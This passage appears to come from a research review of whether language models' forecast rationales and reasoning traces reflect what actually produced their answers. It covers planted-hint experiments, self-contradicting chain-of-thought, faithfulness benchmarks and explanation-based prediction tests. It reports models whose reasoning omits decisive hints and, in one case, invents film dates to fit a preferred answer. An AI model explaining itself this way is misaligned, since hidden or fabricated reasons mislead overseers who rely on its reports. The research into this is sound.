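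They acknowledge that the study is observational and that good coverage of a subject in the training data could improve both memory and forecasts, but they still conclude that developers should prioritize reducing false memories. Their results are better for suggesting causes to test. For example, if the Opus agent wrongly remembered that the house had rejected a similar bill, an analyst could add the correct result to the frozen pages, rerun the forecast, and compare it with a forecast made after a placebo edit.

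### Repairing the supposed cause

Editing the evidence can show what influenced a single forecast. To test whether a flaw makes a model less accurate in general, developers can try to remove the flaw and score the model on new questions.

If an agent misses people's incentives, the repair might be an extra instruction to list, before forecasting, the people who can decide the outcome, what they stand to gain, and any dates that matter to them, and then to search for each. GPT-5 attributed 60 poor takeover forecasts to missing facts, and the repair for those would be a better supply of facts about new deals.

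Developers then have to check that the agent followed the repair, since it may ignore an instruction. If it did, the search log should show new queries about incentives and dates. Developers also need to test a placebo repair, such as an equally long step that asks for more background on the topic, because any extra research might improve the forecasts.

The questions should be new, because a repair designed around known misses is likely to fix those misses. They should also be too recent to appear in the model's training data. Liptay and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7, whose training data runs to January 2026, seemed to know things about the BTF-2 questions that nobody knew in October 2025, so BTF-2 can't test a repair to that model.

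Testing on new questions also shows the repair's side effects. An agent that looks harder for incentives will find them for bills that never pass, and may raise its forecasts for those too. Testing only on the questions the agent missed would make such a repair look better than it is.

Paleka and colleagues ran a similar experiment on inconsistency. Their system asked GPT-4o-mini several related questions and adjusted its answers so they agreed. The forecasts became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but they didn't reliably become more consistent on other checks or more accurate. So contradictions on the checks used for the adjustment were probably a symptom of poor forecasting, not a major cause of it. Those were the negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence checks, all of which a forecaster can pass by answering 50% every time. The researchers didn't try the conditional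 check, whose violations were more closely related to accuracy.

A repair can also work without visibly improving the overall score. Suppose that missed incentives spoil 6 of 1,417 forecasts, all for events that happen, and that the repair raises each forecast from 30% to 70%. The squared error on each falls from 0.49 to 0.09, but the average over all questions falls by only 0.0017. According to Liptay and colleagues, BTF-2 can detect differences of about 0.004.

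It is better to decide beforehand which questions the repair should help, such as those on which an official with a deadline could settle the outcome. If 300 questions are of this kind and contain all six errors, the average gain on them is 0.008. With only 300 questions, however, the smallest detectable difference rises to about 0.009, which is still slightly larger than the gain. About 350 such questions with the same rate of errors would be enough. An improvement on them larger than the placebo's would be good evidence that missed incentives were reducing the agent's accuracy.

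## Do rationales help to predict and correct a model's errors?

A rationale that leaves out part of what produced a forecast might still help an analyst predict how the model will answer similar questions, or show which forecasts to correct and by how much. Researchers disagree about how useful rationales are for these purposes. The main evidence against them comes from experiments in which researchers know what influenced an answer because they introduced the influence themselves.

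### Planted hints

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, recounts the history of these experiments. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The features changed models' answers, but the written reasoning didn't mention them. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic planted six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time.

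Young ran a similar test on 12 reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, with 498 exam questions that ranged from general academic subjects to graduate-level science.

1. Each model answered every question without a hint.
2. It answered again with a hint that pointed to a wrong option.
3. If the model switched to that option, Young counted the hint as having influenced it.
4. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint. As a second method, Young searched the reasoning for keywords and had three other models judge the unclear cases.

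| What the hint claimed | Switched answers | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, by the second method |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's hidden data list this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
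| A stolen answer key gives this answer | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Claude classified the reasoning as acknowledging the hint in 69.7% of all these cases. The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and was not clearly higher for larger models.

The lowest rate in the table is probably too low. Young ran each prompt once, so a model that would have switched to the same option by chance also counts as influenced. A sixth hint, which contained no words and only moved the wrong option to the top of the list, gives a rough idea of how often this happens. Models switched to that option in 186 of 5,976 runs, or 3%. If 186 of the 650 switches in the table's first row were also chance, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in none of them, the rate for the remaining switches would be about 50%. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, calls models' explanations "questionably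 faithful" but objects to faithfulness tests that rely on single runs, because both answers and explanations vary between runs.

The result also depends on what counts as an acknowledgement. For the professor's opinion, the keyword search and Claude differ by 43 points. A keyword search would count reasoning that names the professor and then argues for the option on other grounds, but Claude might not. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of the influential hints in Young's test and 39% in Anthropic's. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement.

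For an analyst who sees only the rationale, the most worrying result is that a simple keyword count found the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement. Another possibility is that a model asked to pick one of four options may write too little in its final answer to mention the hint. A forecast rationale has more room for reasons, although the Opus agent still left Piwuna's hedge out of the strike rationale.

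None of these experiments involved forecasting. A professor's supposed opinion is a distraction in an exam question, whereas a news article is evidence that a forecaster should cite. That may be why the Eternis forecaster's reasoning mentioned nearly every false article it adopted. The hint experiments show that explanations can omit a decisive influence, but not how often forecast rationales do.

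### Contradictions without a planted hint

Planted hints are artificial, so Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning in ordinary questions in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*. For example, they asked models whether Lota in Chile has a larger area than Buffalo in New York, and separately whether Buffalo has a larger area than Lota. A model that answers yes to both contradicts itself.

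The researchers wrote 7,400 such pairs, comparing things like the areas of places, the lengths of books and the release dates of films. Ten leading models answered each question ten times. The researchers classified a pair as unfaithful only if it met three conditions:

- the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points;
- across the whole group of similar questions, the model leaned towards yes or towards no;
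- the question it did worse on was the one whose correct answer went against that lean.

Between 3.2% and 19.6% of the pairs met all three. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest rate, 3.2%, when it could reason briefly before answering, and 16.3% when it answered without reasoning first. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones may have different rates.

In one pair of questions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet compared the release dates of two films. It answered yes in 25 of 25 runs, and in 23 of 25 when the films were swapped. Its reasoning gave different dates for the same film, each supporting the answer. An analyst who read only one of these explanations would diagnose a factual mistake about a film. The pair suggests that the model was leaning towards yes and produced a date to fit that answer.

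Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that the wording of a question might instead affect which date the model recalls, and that the date might then determine the answer. They think this is less likely, partly because the leans were systematic and probes could detect them to some extent before the reasoning began.

An analyst could apply the same design to forecasts by asking a model whether a bill will pass and, in a separate session, whether it will fail. Consistency checks compare the two probabilities, but reading the two rationales together would also show whether the model described the same evidence differently to suit each answer.

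Analysts of errors also have a selection problem, because they read the reasoning behind wrong answers, which may be unfaithful more often than the reasoning behind right ones. For *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), two experts labeled over 1,000 reasoning traces from four models on logic, mathematics, biology and general knowledge. They judged the reasoning unfaithful for 204 of 393 wrong answers (52%) and 185 of 790 right ones (23%).

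This gap may be less of a problem for error analysis than it looks. The experts couldn't observe what happened inside the models, so they relied on signs in the text, such as skipped steps and contradictions. Poor reasoning produces both those signs and wrong answers. Some of the 204 traces may therefore accurately record bad reasoning, which is what an error analyst hopes to find.

### Predicting a model's answers from its explanations

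Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, start from what an explanation contains instead of what it omits. They reason that a faithful explanation should help someone predict the model's answers to related questions, and they test this in four steps:

1. A model reads a description of, say, a patient, decides whether the patient has heart disease, and explains its decision.
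2. The researchers pick a second patient from the same dataset who differs from the first in at most two respects, such as age and blood pressure.
3. Another model, the observer, sees the first patient, the model's decision and the second patient. It predicts the model's decision on the second patient, once without the explanation and once with it.
4. The first model decides the second case, which shows whether the observer was right.

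The researchers then calculate how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the observer is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%, so the observer makes 30% fewer mistakes.

The study tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets, covering subjects such as diabetes, income and moral dilemmas. For every model, explanations raised the average accuracy of five observers. The increase ranged from 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, a normalized gain of 11.0% to 36.5%. Reasoning traces led to the same conclusion as explanations written for users.

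An incomplete explanation can still help an observer predict a model's decisions. Suppose a model bases its decision on chest pain, age and cholesterol but mentions only the first two. An observer who reads the explanation will better predict the model's decision for a second patient who differs in age, but will predict wrongly for one who differs in cholesterol. A hint experiment would record only that the explanation left out cholesterol.

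Most of the gain doesn't depend on a model explaining itself, however. Observers did almost as well when the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. The average gain for each family ranged from 30.2% to 35.9% with the model's own explanations and from 28.0% to 33.2% with the substitutes, so a model's own explanations added only 1.7 to 4.3 points. All five families showed this advantage, which Mayne and colleagues take as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. But about nine-tenths of the benefit came from text that any capable model could have written about the same answer, a result similar to Nisbett and Wilson's with students.

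The method is also harder to apply to forecasting, because two forecasting questions rarely differ in just one or two respects, while each case in these datasets is a short list of features that needs a yes or a no. The gain is also an average, and depending on the model, 6% to 15% of explanations left all five observers with the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose not to swerve a vehicle, so that four men died instead of four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, the model swerved. An analyst who investigates a single miss can't tell from the average whether its rationale is misleading.

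Researchers could adapt the test to forecasting, though none of the studies described here has done so. An observer would read the Nigerian strike question, the agent's 72% and its rationale, then predict what the agent would answer if the deadline were a month earlier or the union federation had issued no ultimatum. If the rationale made these predictions more accurate, it would contain information about how the agent forecasts.

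An observer may also be able to predict a model's forecast without being able to predict its error. From the strike rationale, an observer might correctly predict that the agent will give about 70% when another union threatens to strike. But to know whether 70% is too high, the observer has to learn from another source how often such unions carry out their threats.

A reasoning trace may also contain information that people and models miss when they read it. Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026), in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, trained a model to predict from a single trace how likely the original model was to repeat its answer and which parts of the prompt would change the answer if removed. The trained model beat GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which read the same traces without special training. It did worse without the reasoning, so some of the information was in that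 text.

Those tasks were mathematics, fact-checking and logic, and the original models were small. The result still matters for audits like the one in which GPT-5 sorted takeover forecasts by cause, because GPT-5 read the forecasts in the ordinary way, for their arguments. The useful signals might be patterns of wording that have little to do with the stated argument, and a better reader of arguments would then miss them too.

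### Correcting a forecast from its rationale

Liptay and colleagues built a better forecasting system for BTF-2 and list five methods that improve accuracy, one of which is to detect biases in the rationales and correct for them. They report a score only for the complete system, so readers cannot tell how much this method contributed.

The paper's other results suggest that correcting rationales may not have contributed much. A plain average of four agents' forecasts, without any correction of rationales, scored 0.125. That closes nearly half of the gap between the Opus agent's 0.130 and the complete system's 0.119. The average was also as good as the complete system at telling likely events from unlikely ones. The system's remaining lead was in calibration, where its penalty was 0.002, against 0.007 for the average. Correcting biased rationales might have produced that lead, but so might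 another of the five methods, which adjusts probabilities to the agents' past record and requires no text.

Researchers could test whether rationales help by running the system without the correction step, with it, and with a version of it that sees the question and the probability but not the rationale. If a rule such as "lower high forecasts of dramatic events" improves the score just as much without the rationale, the correction works because those forecasts are predictably too high, and the rationale has added nothing.

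Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that a model able to identify its own failures could use those diagnoses to correct them. They propose this as a way to train models and don't test it on forecasts.

### Training on explanations written with hindsight

The evidence from company takeovers is stronger, because Jajal and colleagues removed the explanations and measured the difference. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 1,244 past deals, using reports produced in two stages. First, an agent with access to everything published about a deal, including its outcome, wrote a post-mortem identifying the early signs that had proved important. Then GPT-5.1 wrote a report as if it were forecasting at an earlier date. It could cite only evidence available by that date, but it used the post-mortem to decide what to emphasise.

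The researchers scored the forecasts with a class-balanced Brier score, which gives good and bad outcomes for shareholders equal weight even though most deals go through. On new deals, the full system scored 0.151, and the system without guidance from hindsight scored 0.183 (lower is better). Calibration accounted for 0.023 of the 0.032 difference.

The reports were also more useful to read. For each new deal, GPT-5 listed the risks and reassuring facts that an analyst could have found when it was announced. The fine-tuned model's reports covered 50.2% of these items, compared with 21.5% for the original GPT-4o's.

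These are real gains on deals that the model hadn't seen in training, but they don't show that a rationale gives the cause of a forecast. The training reports came from a different model, which was not describing how GPT-4o had reached any forecast. GPT-4o learned from them which facts tend to matter. Similarly, a chess coach's notes on old games can improve a student's play without describing what the student had been thinking.

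The improvement also doesn't show that the fine-tuned model's new reports are faithful. Training may have changed how the model weighs a hostile shareholder, but its report may not mention that shareholder even when it affects the forecast. Text can improve forecasts simply because it is useful to train on. Other parts of the training helped about as much. The score was worse by 0.030 when the researchers did not blend market prices into the probabilities that GPT-4o learned to give.

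### Do the categories predict new misses?

FutureSearch, which employs everyone who wrote the BTF-2 paper, takes the most favourable view of rationales. It argues that the facts, arguments and simple models behind a forecast are often worth more than the forecast itself, because a reader can check a fact or change an assumption and see what follows. FutureSearch has clients for a forecasting system built around readable reasons, so it stands to gain if people accept this argument. The BTF-2 paper declares no competing interests.

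The argument is about what readers can learn about the world, and it may well be right. Good evidence on Nigerian strikes would help them even if none of it had affected the agent's 72% forecast. Sceptics such as Young ask a different question, whether the text reports what produced the answer, so they could be right too.

They could also agree to trust an error category if it predicts misses on new questions. An analyst would define the category from old misses, then apply it to the rationales for new questions before anyone knows the outcomes. After the questions resolve, the analyst would compare the average forecast with how often the events happened.

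Suppose 200 new rationales receive the label "takes a threat at face value". Their forecasts average 60%, but only 45% of the events happen. Among unlabelled forecasts that also average 60%, 59% of the events happen. The labelled forecasts were about 15 points too high, so the analyst can lower later forecasts with that label by a similar amount. The comparison must use forecasts of similar size, because an overconfident model's high forecasts will be too high whatever its rationales contain.

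With 200 forecasts, the standard error of the 45% is about 3.5 points, so chance would rarely produce a 15-point gap. With only 24 forecasts, the number of serious errors in BTF-2, the standard error would be about 10 points, and chance could easily produce the gap. Analysts would therefore have to label hundreds of rationales, most of them for forecasts that turn out well. A model could do the labelling if people checked a sample.

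A category could pass this test even if it doesn't describe the cause of the errors. Lowering the forecasts labelled with it would still improve the score, but only a repair test could show whether telling the model to distrust threats would also improve it.

None of the studies described here has tested an error category in this way. The audits of BTF-2 and of the takeover forecasts covered only questions whose outcomes were already known. FutureSearch could run such a test by having people or models without access to the outcomes apply its five BTF-2 categories to Opus 4.6's rationales on the new questions in BTF-3.
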